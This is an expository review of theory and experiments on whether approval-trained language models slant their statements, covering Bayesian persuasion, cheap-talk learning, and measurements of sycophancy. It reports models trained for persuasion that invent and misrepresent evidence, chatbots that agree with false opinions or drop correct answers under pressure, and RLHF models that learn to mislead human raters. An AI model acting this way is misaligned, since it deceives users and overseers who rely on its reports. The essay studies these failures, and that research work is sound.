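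Whether a model trained on approval gains by slanting its statements depends on how approval rises with the user's opinion of a plan. If approval rises in a straight line, the model gains nothing by slanting its statements to a rational user who knows its habits, because the user's average opinion stays the same. If the user gives a thumbs-up only when fairly confident that the plan is good, the model can gain by slanting, as the prosecutor does.

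A large bias doesn't necessarily make a committed sender secretive. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist whose ideal policy is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω is the policy that is best for society and ω\* is an extreme policy that the lobbyist's employer favours. If α is above 1/2, the lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything, and if α is below 1/2, the lobbyist commissions no study. How extreme ω\* is makes no difference. How much the receiver learns depends here on how much the lobbyist's ideal policy changes with ω, whereas in cheap talk it depends on how far apart the two sides' preferences are.

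Real industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, which this example doesn't predict. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the audience isn't fully rational, lobbyists can't commit to honest reporting, or lobbyists' payoffs differ from those in the example. The first two explanations would also be problems for applying the theory to chatbots.

Kamenica and Lin show that, leaving aside rare borderline cases, a sender benefits from being able to commit if and only if its best rule involves chance, as the prosecutor's does. When the receiver has two possible actions and there are many possible states, the sender benefits under about three-quarters of all combinations of preferences. A prosecutor who could commit but had to treat identical cases identically would reveal the truth, because doing so would win convictions in 30 per cent of cases rather than none.

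In an online forum post, *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) suggested using these results about curvature to think about learning from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that developers choose an AI's reward, so they could simply penalise it for withholding information. He thought the much bigger challenge was getting the AI to tell the truth, which the theory assumes it does.

### What a misaligned adviser leaves the user

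The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor, but a user who asks about many things at once might gain something. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) puts limits on how much. In its model, the user guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. An AI knows all the answers and wants the user to guess "yes" as often as possible. It commits to the scheme for informing the user that is best for itself, and the user knows the scheme. If several schemes are equally good for the AI, Yachbes and Tardos assume it uses the one best for the user, so their results are upper limits.

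Let R₀ be the user's expected score without the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the expected score with the AI is at most (n + R₀)/2, so the AI's messages remove at most half of the user's expected mistakes. Since a user can get at least half of the facts right without help, the score with the AI is at most 3/2 times the score without it.

The proof starts from a trade-off between the user's score and the number of "yes" guesses. For each fact, count one point if the user guesses correctly and another if the user guesses "yes". When the true answer is "yes", the total is 2 or 0, and when it is "no", the total is always 1. The user's score plus the number of "yes" guesses therefore can't exceed n plus the number of facts whose answer is "yes". So if the AI can get the user to guess "yes" often, the user's score can't be very high.

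The AI can always get a good number of "yes" guesses. It makes up a second set of facts, drawn at random with the same probabilities as the real one, and shows the user both without saying which is real. The user considers each equally likely to be the real one, so is willing to guess "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's best scheme must get at least as many "yes" guesses as this one, and putting that number into the trade-off gives the limit.

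If the facts are independent of one another, the user gains nothing, because the AI can treat each fact as the prosecutor treats a defendant. If the facts are slightly connected, the user gains little. For example, if there are ten facts and every combination of answers is at least 90 per cent as likely as it would be under independence, the AI's help adds at most one correct guess.

Stronger connections between facts help the user more, because a message meant to get a "yes" on one fact can reveal the truth about others. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six connected facts in which the user gets 3.1 right on average without the AI and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the AI's four messages leaves the user certain about four of the facts and evenly divided on the other two. Even so, the AI gets five "yes" guesses on average when only 2.9 of the answers are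 "yes", and with an honest adviser the user would get all six right. The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but its exact value is still unknown.

These results support only a weak form of the view that trained statements are slanted but useful. Listening to the model never leaves a rational user who knows the scheme worse off, but it may not help.

Collina and colleagues are more optimistic about users who can consult several models. They imagine a doctor using AI models that each favour one company's drugs. If every drug company has such a model, the biases cancel out on average. They prove that in equilibrium the doctor then does as well as with a perfectly aligned model, provided such a model could have shown the doctor the best treatment. The theorem requires that some weighted average of the models' objectives is close to the user's. Approval training may not satisfy this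 condition, because it tends to push every company's model in the same direction, towards what people like to hear.

### Training a model to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small model in a game based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, rewarding it for moving another model towards a given position on debate topics. Over three rounds, the average shift it produced rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. Across the models they studied, the most common techniques were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact. It is hard to tell in open-ended debates whether a model's evidence is real, so these techniques may be less benign than they sound.

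In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues avoided this problem by using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. Each of their 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented evidence detectable. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors, and a larger model played the juror. After each of three arguments, the juror stated the probability it assigned to the defendant's guilt. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in this probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They instructed the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

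The training made both models much more persuasive and much less honest. With a stubborn juror who started at a 10 per cent probability of guilt, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps. For Qwen3-8B, the average increase went from 37 points to 86. In the test cases with stubborn jurors, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Qwen3-4B invented evidence in nearly every case after training with a stubborn juror, and in 73 per cent of cases after training with a neutral one.

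In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub. It also misrepresented real evidence, claiming that only one of the defendants could get into the room where the bag was found, although according to the record the key was on the outside of the door. Misrepresentation also became more common with training. It was among the techniques most strongly associated with large shifts in the juror's belief, as were some legitimate techniques such as logical argument, but the reward didn't depend on whether a technique was legitimate.

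Some of the invention was unintentional. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own invented claims were true. The models answered that some were, and training made them worse at recognising the false ones.

Persuasion with commitment can't explain these results. If a juror correctly starts at 10 per cent and knows the prosecutor's habits, its final belief must still average 10 per cent. The jurors in this study averaged about 96 per cent. They didn't meet those conditions, because Wei and colleagues had told them that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever it revealed was "always true". With an average so close to certainty, their final beliefs also could not differ much between strong and weak cases. Training a model against a trusting listener can apparently produce statements much closer to empty than the slanted but informative ones the theory predicts.

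Wei and colleagues' most effective remedy combined three measures. They listed the permitted and forbidden techniques in the prompt, trained the models on examples of clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden technique that a judging model detected. This reduced the number of forbidden techniques per case by 72.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 60.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The models still became more persuasive, with belief shifts growing by 31.0 and 48.5 per cent.

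Instructions and clean examples alone had an effect at first, but it faded as training continued. Teaching the models to detect invented claims made them nearly perfect at it but barely changed how they argued. The penalty worked better against coercive techniques, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against distortion of the facts. Distortion matters more for whether statements are informative.

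The study used small models and simulated jurors, and it rewarded changes in belief directly, while ordinary approval training rewards answers people like. It is therefore better evidence about what a persuasion reward can do than about how often ordinary chatbots invent things. It also supports Neyman's point, because the prosecutor in the theory must report results truthfully, while these models had to learn to do so from a separate penalty.

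### Whether users know the model's habits

Bayes' rule offers little protection to a user who is wrong about a model's habits. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who is trying to discover a pattern and tells a chatbot their current guess. The chatbot produces examples that fit the guess, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. On average, such users are exactly as likely to hold any given hypothesis after the conversation as before it. Each example looks like evidence but carries no information about the pattern, because it depends on what the user believes and not on the truth.

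Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated users who reason perfectly but differ in what they know about the chatbot. In each round, the chatbot either reports a random fact or makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just expressed, true or not. When the chatbot always supported the user's opinion, half of the users who believed it was impartial became at least 99 per cent sure of something false within 100 rounds. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the risk but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention.

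Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was as they talked to it, became certain of falsehoods less often, though they were still vulnerable. Chandra and colleagues compare them to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. But their remaining risk must be small, so knowing the chatbot's habits helps a great deal. If a user starts at even odds and has accurate expectations about the range of chatbots they might meet, Bayes' rule implies that they become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over those chatbots.

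Real people don't always use such knowledge. Chandra and colleagues describe two chatbot users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling into false beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow themselves wrote that if persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be why.

People could also learn a model's habits from experience. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who doesn't know the sender's rule but sees the true state after every round and keeps a tally. They find that the sender's best rule for a receiver who knows the rule can work badly with one who is still learning it. It often leaves the receiver almost indifferent between two actions, so a small error in the tally changes the decision.

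The prosecutor's case shows how this can help the receiver. Suppose the judge has seen the truth behind 100 past "guilty" reports and convicts only if at least half of those defendants were guilty. Under the prosecutor's original rule, the record meets that threshold only slightly more than 50 per cent of the time, so the conviction rate falls from 60 per cent to about 32. If the prosecutor implicates two in seven innocent defendants instead of three, 60 per cent of the people implicated are guilty. The record then almost always meets the threshold, and the conviction rate is about 49 per cent. The judge is now right nearly 80 per cent of the time instead of 70. A sender can therefore gain by being more honest when receivers are still learning its habits.

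This kind of learning works only if the receiver often finds out the truth. Probine and colleagues' upper limit on what the sender loses through the receiver's errors is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

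## The view that a trained model is a learner, not a strategist

In economists' models of communication, a speaker works out how a listener will react and chooses words accordingly. Approval training includes no such step. People who see a trained model as a learner expect its statements to depend on what it knew at the start, what the reward favours and how strongly training optimises for that reward. These statements may be more or less informative than those in any equilibrium of the economists' models.

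### Training as reweighting

Imagine an algorithm that could set the probability of every possible answer separately. The objective in approval training would then have an exact solution:

tuned(y) = start(y) × e^(β × r(y)) / Z

Here start(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the tuned probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases a theory of sycophancy on this formula. Its β measures optimisation pressure, so a larger β means harder training. This β is the inverse of the penalty weight that Lambert's textbook calls β.

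The formula has no term for a listener. If two answers have the same reward, training leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. Any information the starting model had about the truth is in its probabilities, and some of that information can survive training on a reward that does not depend on the truth.

Suppose a user states an opinion and the model either agrees or disagrees. Half of such opinions are right. The starting model agrees with 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Agreement earns one extra unit of reward either way, which is what a reward model learns if raters choose the agreeable answer about 73 per cent of the time. At β = 3, training multiplies the weight on agreeing by e³, or about 20.1. The chance of agreeing with a wrong opinion becomes

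(0.3 × 20.1) / (0.3 × 20.1 + 0.7) = 0.90

The same sum for a right opinion gives 0.99.

| β | Agrees when user is right | Agrees when user is wrong | Mutual information (bits) | Chance user is right after "yes" | Chance user is wrong after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% | 0.30 | 75% | 88% |
| 1 | 96% | 54% | 0.19 | 64% | 92% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% | 0.04 | 53% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.006 | 50% | 95% |

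A user who accepts the model's verdict is correct 80 per cent of the time with the starting model and 55 per cent of the time at β = 3. The model's agreement now gives the user almost no information. Its disagreement is more informative than before, but the model disagrees in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from 40.

In the formula behind the table, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whether the user is right or wrong. Those odds start at 9 to 1 for right opinions and 3 to 7 for wrong ones, so they are 21 times higher when the user is right, however large β becomes. The model's answers therefore never become completely independent of the truth, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender conveys nothing once its bias reaches 1/4. The difference has little practical value at β = 5, where a user would see about one disagreement in every 120 answers.

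The example also assumes that raters never notice the truth. Suppose they sometimes do, and agreeing with a wrong opinion earns only 0.2 extra units while agreeing with a right one still earns 1. At β = 3, the model agrees with 44 per cent of wrong opinions, up from 30. This makes it more sycophantic by Shapira and colleagues' measure, which is the rate of agreement with false opinions. Yet the mutual information has risen from 0.30 to 0.34 bits, because the model now endorses nearly every right opinion. An increase in their measure therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's answers have become less informative. Whether they have depends on how much the reward for agreeing differs between right and wrong opinions.

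### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for how training changes any behaviour that one can score, such as agreement, hedging or length. If g(y) is the score of answer y, the change in its average is

Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z

Training amplifies the behaviour exactly when the covariance over the starting model's answers is positive, which means that answers with more of the behaviour tend to get larger weights.

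For agreement, which an answer either shows or doesn't, the rule becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight e^(β × r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. With a wrong opinion and β = 3, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × (20.1 − 1) / 6.7, or about 0.60, which takes the model from 30 per cent agreement to 90.

The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model is nearly certain. A model that began by endorsing a falsehood once in 1,000 answers would endorse it only 2 per cent of the time at β = 3. So a user could reasonably trust a tuned model more on matters that the starting model knew well. Tuning does the most harm where the starting model leans only moderately towards the truth, as it does on many questions where people want a second opinion.

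When optimisation pressure is weak, e^(β × r) is approximately 1 + βr, so only average rewards matter. Training then increases agreement with a false opinion if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call this difference in averages the mean reward gap.

Under strong training pressure, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, an unusually tactful one, scores 2. Corrections average only 0.2, so gentle training increases agreement. A model that began by agreeing half the time would agree 62 per cent of the time at β = 1. Once β passes about 2.2, corrections become more common than agreement, and at β = 3 the model would agree only 33 per cent of the time. The reversal can also go the other way if a few flattering answers have very high scores.

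The same thing happens in best-of-N selection, which involves no further training: a system draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score. If agreement always scored highest, a model that endorses a wrong opinion in 30 per cent of single answers would have that endorsement returned 76 per cent of the time with four draws and 94 per cent with eight. Shapira and colleagues derive a covariance rule for this case too, in which an answer's weight depends on its rank among the model's possible answers. This rule is exact for best-of-N selection, whereas real training only approximates the ideal described by the reweighting formula.

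### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can only amplify a preference for agreement that is already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, which is zero if raters are evenly split and about 0.4 if 60 per cent prefer agreement. They average this over all pairs to measure rater bias. If raters' choices fit the standard formula for preferences and the data are unlimited, the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals this average exactly.

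Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds of choosing it are negative. Suppose they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 60 per cent of the time in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the answer is so plainly wrong that they prefer it only 1 per cent of the time. They then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the rare strong rejections outweigh the many slight preferences. Weak training on this reward would reduce sycophancy. Raters who firmly reject blatant falsehoods can therefore offset a good deal of mild flattery, though only on questions where they recognise the falsehood.

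Real choices may not fit the formula. A single score per answer can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the learned reward disfavours agreement even though raters lean towards it. They also prove that a large enough bias among raters carries over to the learned reward despite the poor fit. If every preference lies between 10 and 90 per cent and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 (raters splitting about 55 to 45) guarantees a reward for agreement.

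This bias favours whatever view the prompt expresses, so collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute doesn't cancel it. Raters might favour answers that agree with a user who wants higher taxes and also with one who wants lower taxes. The reward model would then learn to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such a bias. Raters may like supportive answers, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained this way are more sycophantic than models trained on independent ratings, but they haven't tested this.

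### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a mistaken hint from the user to questions from general-knowledge and reasoning tests. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored 128 answers to each prompt, 64 written under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

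The mean reward gap also predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues applied this selection to a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the other prompts. A public version of the same model that had gone through approval training was more sycophantic than the version from before that training.

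On most of these prompts, the reward favoured the correction, so more pressure made answers more accurate. Training for approval therefore does not always work against accuracy. However, the questions had known answers, and raters can often recognise a well-known fact. The share of prompts that reward agreement could be quite different for business plans or medical symptoms, where raters have less information to judge by.

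Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that tone may have affected the measurement. The instruction to support the user may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and reward models may prefer an encouraging or assertive tone. The reward models tested are also small by 2026 standards, and developers of the leading chatbots don't generally publish theirs.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

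If the reward for agreement causes the problem, a developer could subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that works. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they find the one closest to the ordinary tuned model, measuring closeness in the same way as the training penalty does. Developers would obtain it by subtracting λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false opinion, with

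λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the worked example, m₁ is e³ times m₀, so λ is 1 and exactly cancels the bonus for agreement. The model goes back to endorsing 30 per cent of wrong opinions but still endorses 99 per cent of right ones. Its answers then carry 0.47 bits, more than the starting model's 0.30.

This gain depends on applying the penalty only where the user is wrong, so someone has to know where that is. A developer can do this for trivia questions and hope that the habit spreads to harder ones. A developer who couldn't tell right opinions from wrong ones could penalise all agreement equally. In the example, a penalty of 1 on every agreement would restore the starting model and its 0.30 bits. No uniform penalty could make the odds of agreement more than 21 times higher for right opinions than for wrong ones, because that ratio comes from the starting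 model's knowledge.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds sycophancy down on average. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Either version requires a reliable detector of agreement. A model can endorse a view by choosing which facts to mention, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their minimal penalty in training, so we don't know how much usefulness it would preserve.

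### A learner facing an alert listener

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the reward stays fixed while the model changes. But a listener who notices that a model flatters will start to discount what it says. Calvano and colleagues study what a simple learner does when the listener adjusts immediately. Their sender is the payoff table described earlier, used in a version of Crawford and Sobel's problem with 21 evenly spaced states. The listener always knows the sender's current habits and responds as well as possible.

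When the learner and the listener want the same thing, learning produces very informative messages. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 states, any outcome the learner settles on delivers at least 98 per cent of the possible benefit, even if the learner begins by babbling. The guarantee improves as the number of states grows. But in the main simulations the learner never became fully honest. It occasionally sent random messages to test them, so the listener treated every message with some caution and chose actions a little closer to the middle. The learner then got higher payoffs by exaggerating to make up for this caution, and the most extreme states ended up sharing messages.

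When the bias is above 0.025, none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable for this learner. It could settle only close to one of those equilibria, so it never settles.

When a message has fallen out of use, the learner still sends it now and then at random. The message then gives no information about the state, so the listener responds with a rating of 0.5. If the bias is 0.1, that is exactly the learner's ideal rating in state 0.4. The message's estimated payoff rises near that state, the learner begins to use it there, and the listener comes to associate it with states near 0.4.

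Now the sender has a reason to use the same message in the states just below, since it wants a slightly higher rating than each state warrants. As it does so, the message's rating falls, and the sender switches to messages from higher states in the states that had the message first. The copying spreads down to the lowest state, whose message falls out of use, and the cycle starts again. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an "escalator". Above a certain threshold it stops, and the sender uses one message, or a few, for all the highest states.

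At any moment during the cycle, most states below the threshold have nearly distinct messages, so a listener who knows the current code can tell those states apart. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender and the listener both did better on average than in the best equilibrium. An equilibrium has to remove every incentive to exaggerate, which it does by making messages vague. The learner keeps responding to those incentives, but the listener recognises each exaggeration at once and is not misled.

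This is encouraging only if the listener keeps up with changes in the code. Someone who learned the code a few cycles ago would misread it. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower listener would get less information, since the learner would over-correct its messages to exploit reactions that had already changed, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. Approval training is closer to this slower case because its reward model is fixed.

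Their learner also can't carry out Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion strategy. The prosecutor in that strategy clears four in seven innocent defendants so that "guilty" stays credible enough for the judge to convict the other three. The learner's payoff table has a separate estimate for each state, so it doesn't account for how messages in one state affect the credibility of messages in another. When the learner tries a different message, the listener can't tell that it is experimenting and so doesn't respond as if the rule had changed. When a defendant is innocent, the table records only that "guilty" currently leads to a conviction and "innocent" doesn't. The learner would therefore come to implicate more and more innocent people, past the point where the judge stops convicting.

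The same objection applies to approval training, which also scores one answer at a time.

### Two learners that settle

Condorelli and Furlan found much more orderly behaviour when both sides learned slowly. Their game had six states, and they ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. All the baseline simulations settled, typically within a million rounds. They were bound to settle eventually because the learners' experimentation faded towards zero, but they mostly settled near an equilibrium. Even at the worst levels of bias, a player could have gained only about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best response.

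For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the messages were as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this game. Below 0.1, complete honesty is possible in equilibrium, but the learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. Learners that experimented for longer came closer to the best equilibrium.

In one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation. In equilibrium, listening can't hurt a rational receiver on average, but this result shows that it can hurt a learning one.

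Similar learners thus settled in one study and cycled in the other. The most likely reasons are that Calvano and colleagues' listener adapts instantly and that their sender never entirely stops experimenting, though neither study isolates the cause. Predicting how a trained model will speak requires knowing such details of its training, which a theory of equilibrium leaves out.

### What simple learners leave out

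A learner that uses a payoff table learns about each state separately. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit of agreeing learned on questions raters couldn't check may spread to questions they could. Honest habits can spread the same way. The reweighting formula also leaves out this spread, since it treats every prompt as a separate problem.

The tables also get far more training. Condorelli and Furlan's learners can encounter each of six states more than 100,000 times, whereas a language model may see a particular prompt only a few times during approval training. The model is therefore unlikely to reach the long-run behaviour that these studies describe. But it already has considerable knowledge and a language whose words have meanings. Calvano and colleagues found that the ordinary meanings of messages tended to prevail if some listeners took them literally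 or if departing from them slightly reduced the sender's payoff.

A learner may also be wrong about what earns approval. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study a learner that can't treat agreement and honesty as separate qualities. It assumes that if agreeing wins approval 70 per cent of the time, honest disagreement must win it 30 per cent of the time. If honesty would actually win approval 80 per cent of the time, a learner that always agrees still sees only its own 70 per cent success rate, concludes that honesty would do worse, and never discovers its mistake.

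In this theory, honesty is the only lasting outcome if honest answers win approval more than half the time and sycophantic ones less than half. If both win approval more than half the time, the learner can get stuck with either. If both fail more than half the time, it can switch back and forth indefinitely, since each failure makes the alternative look better. A learner without the mistaken assumption would become honest whenever honesty won more approval than sycophancy.

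The assumption is questionable for approval training. The algorithm usually samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one, so it can measure the scores of honest answers directly instead of inferring them from the scores of agreeing answers. Xu and colleagues' trap is more plausible if the model has almost stopped producing honest disagreement, because then there are few such answers to score.

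### Language models told to want something

Studies in which real language models play Crawford and Sobel's game avoid the problems of payoff tables. The largest test discussed here, *Truthful AI Advisors*, collected 39,569 messages from eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each prompt gave the model the state, its bias and its goal, and asked for one short message to the receiver.

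By default, the models stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state. On a scale where 1 means that the messages reveal the state completely, seven of the models averaged as follows. (The eighth, Llama-3.3-70B, broke the required format too often to include.)

| Bias | Models' informativeness | Best equilibrium |
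|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium when prompted. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models' success may reflect memory more than calculation, because the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash named the true ones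 with any frequency, in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages.

Playing the equilibrium wouldn't have helped the models. The study calculated the sender's payoffs against a reader who had learned from each model's past messages what they meant. A sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 on average by revealing everything and 0.0496 by using the equilibrium's vague intervals. Adding the bias to the true number gains the sender nothing, since this reader subtracts it. But if the reader takes the number at face value, adding the bias gets the sender almost exactly the rating it wants. The models' default is therefore a sensible way to exploit a trusting audience, and the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness had a higher payoff.

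How informative the messages were also depended on how the reader interpreted them. The study's original software read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made some highly informative messages look almost uninformative. The researchers found the error by checking the messages directly.

The biggest limit on this evidence is that the models learned of their bias from a prompt, and nobody had trained them to want a higher rating. The study also includes no models from before approval training, so it can't show whether that training made them more or less honest. A reward can change behaviour far more than a description of a payoff does. For example, Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned to invent evidence despite instructions to be honest.

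## How far approval departs from truth in practice

Raters often favour the truth, unlike the reward that Wei and colleagues gave their prosecutors. The harm that approval training can do depends on how often raters prefer something else. Researchers have been measuring this rate since 2023, and it varies greatly with what the raters can check.

### How often raters chose agreement over correction

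In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked the chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the text. The chatbots commented more favourably on the same text when the user said they liked it, and less favourably when the user said they disliked it. They also yielded to mild pressure. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly said it had made a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but claimed to be unsure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

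Tests like these can't show whether raters taught the chatbots to behave this way. To investigate this, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, in which raters had marked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the other features were equal. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

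An effect of six points above an even split is small. A 56 to 44 preference for agreement corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, while the worked example in the previous section assumed a gap of 1, so training would have to push about four times as hard to have the same effect. However, the six points are an average over questions where raters could recognise a mistake and questions where they couldn't.

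In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 then scored two answers, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and a truthful one.

The reward model scored the answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction for 95 per cent of the misconceptions. This was probably more because the bare corrections gave no reasons than because the agreeing answers were flattering. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

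People did much the same. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each agreeing answer with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them. When they chose those answers, it was apparently because they couldn't tell which answer was right.

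To produce the false answers in this experiment, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with the user, had it write 4,096 answers to each prompt, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The 45 per cent figure therefore applies to unusually good false answers, not typical ones. But these are the ones to worry about, because strong optimisation pressure also selects for high-scoring answers.

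In another test, the Claude 2 reward model chose among 4,096 answers from the model told to agree. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer it chose endorsed the falsehood about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have chosen a falsehood only about 25 per cent of the time, when no truthful answer was available. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false answer above an available truthful one.

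### Rising approval without rising accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would produce persuasive falsehoods without anyone asking for them. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve algorithmic problems.

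The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how people check code. People mostly tried a couple of simple inputs, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward matched raters' judgements almost as well as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

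Wen and colleagues then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten.

| | Passages, specialised reward | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
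| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the gain in approval was almost all persuasion. With the specialised reward, raters choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. Their accuracy was already poor before training, because three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words properly. But raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

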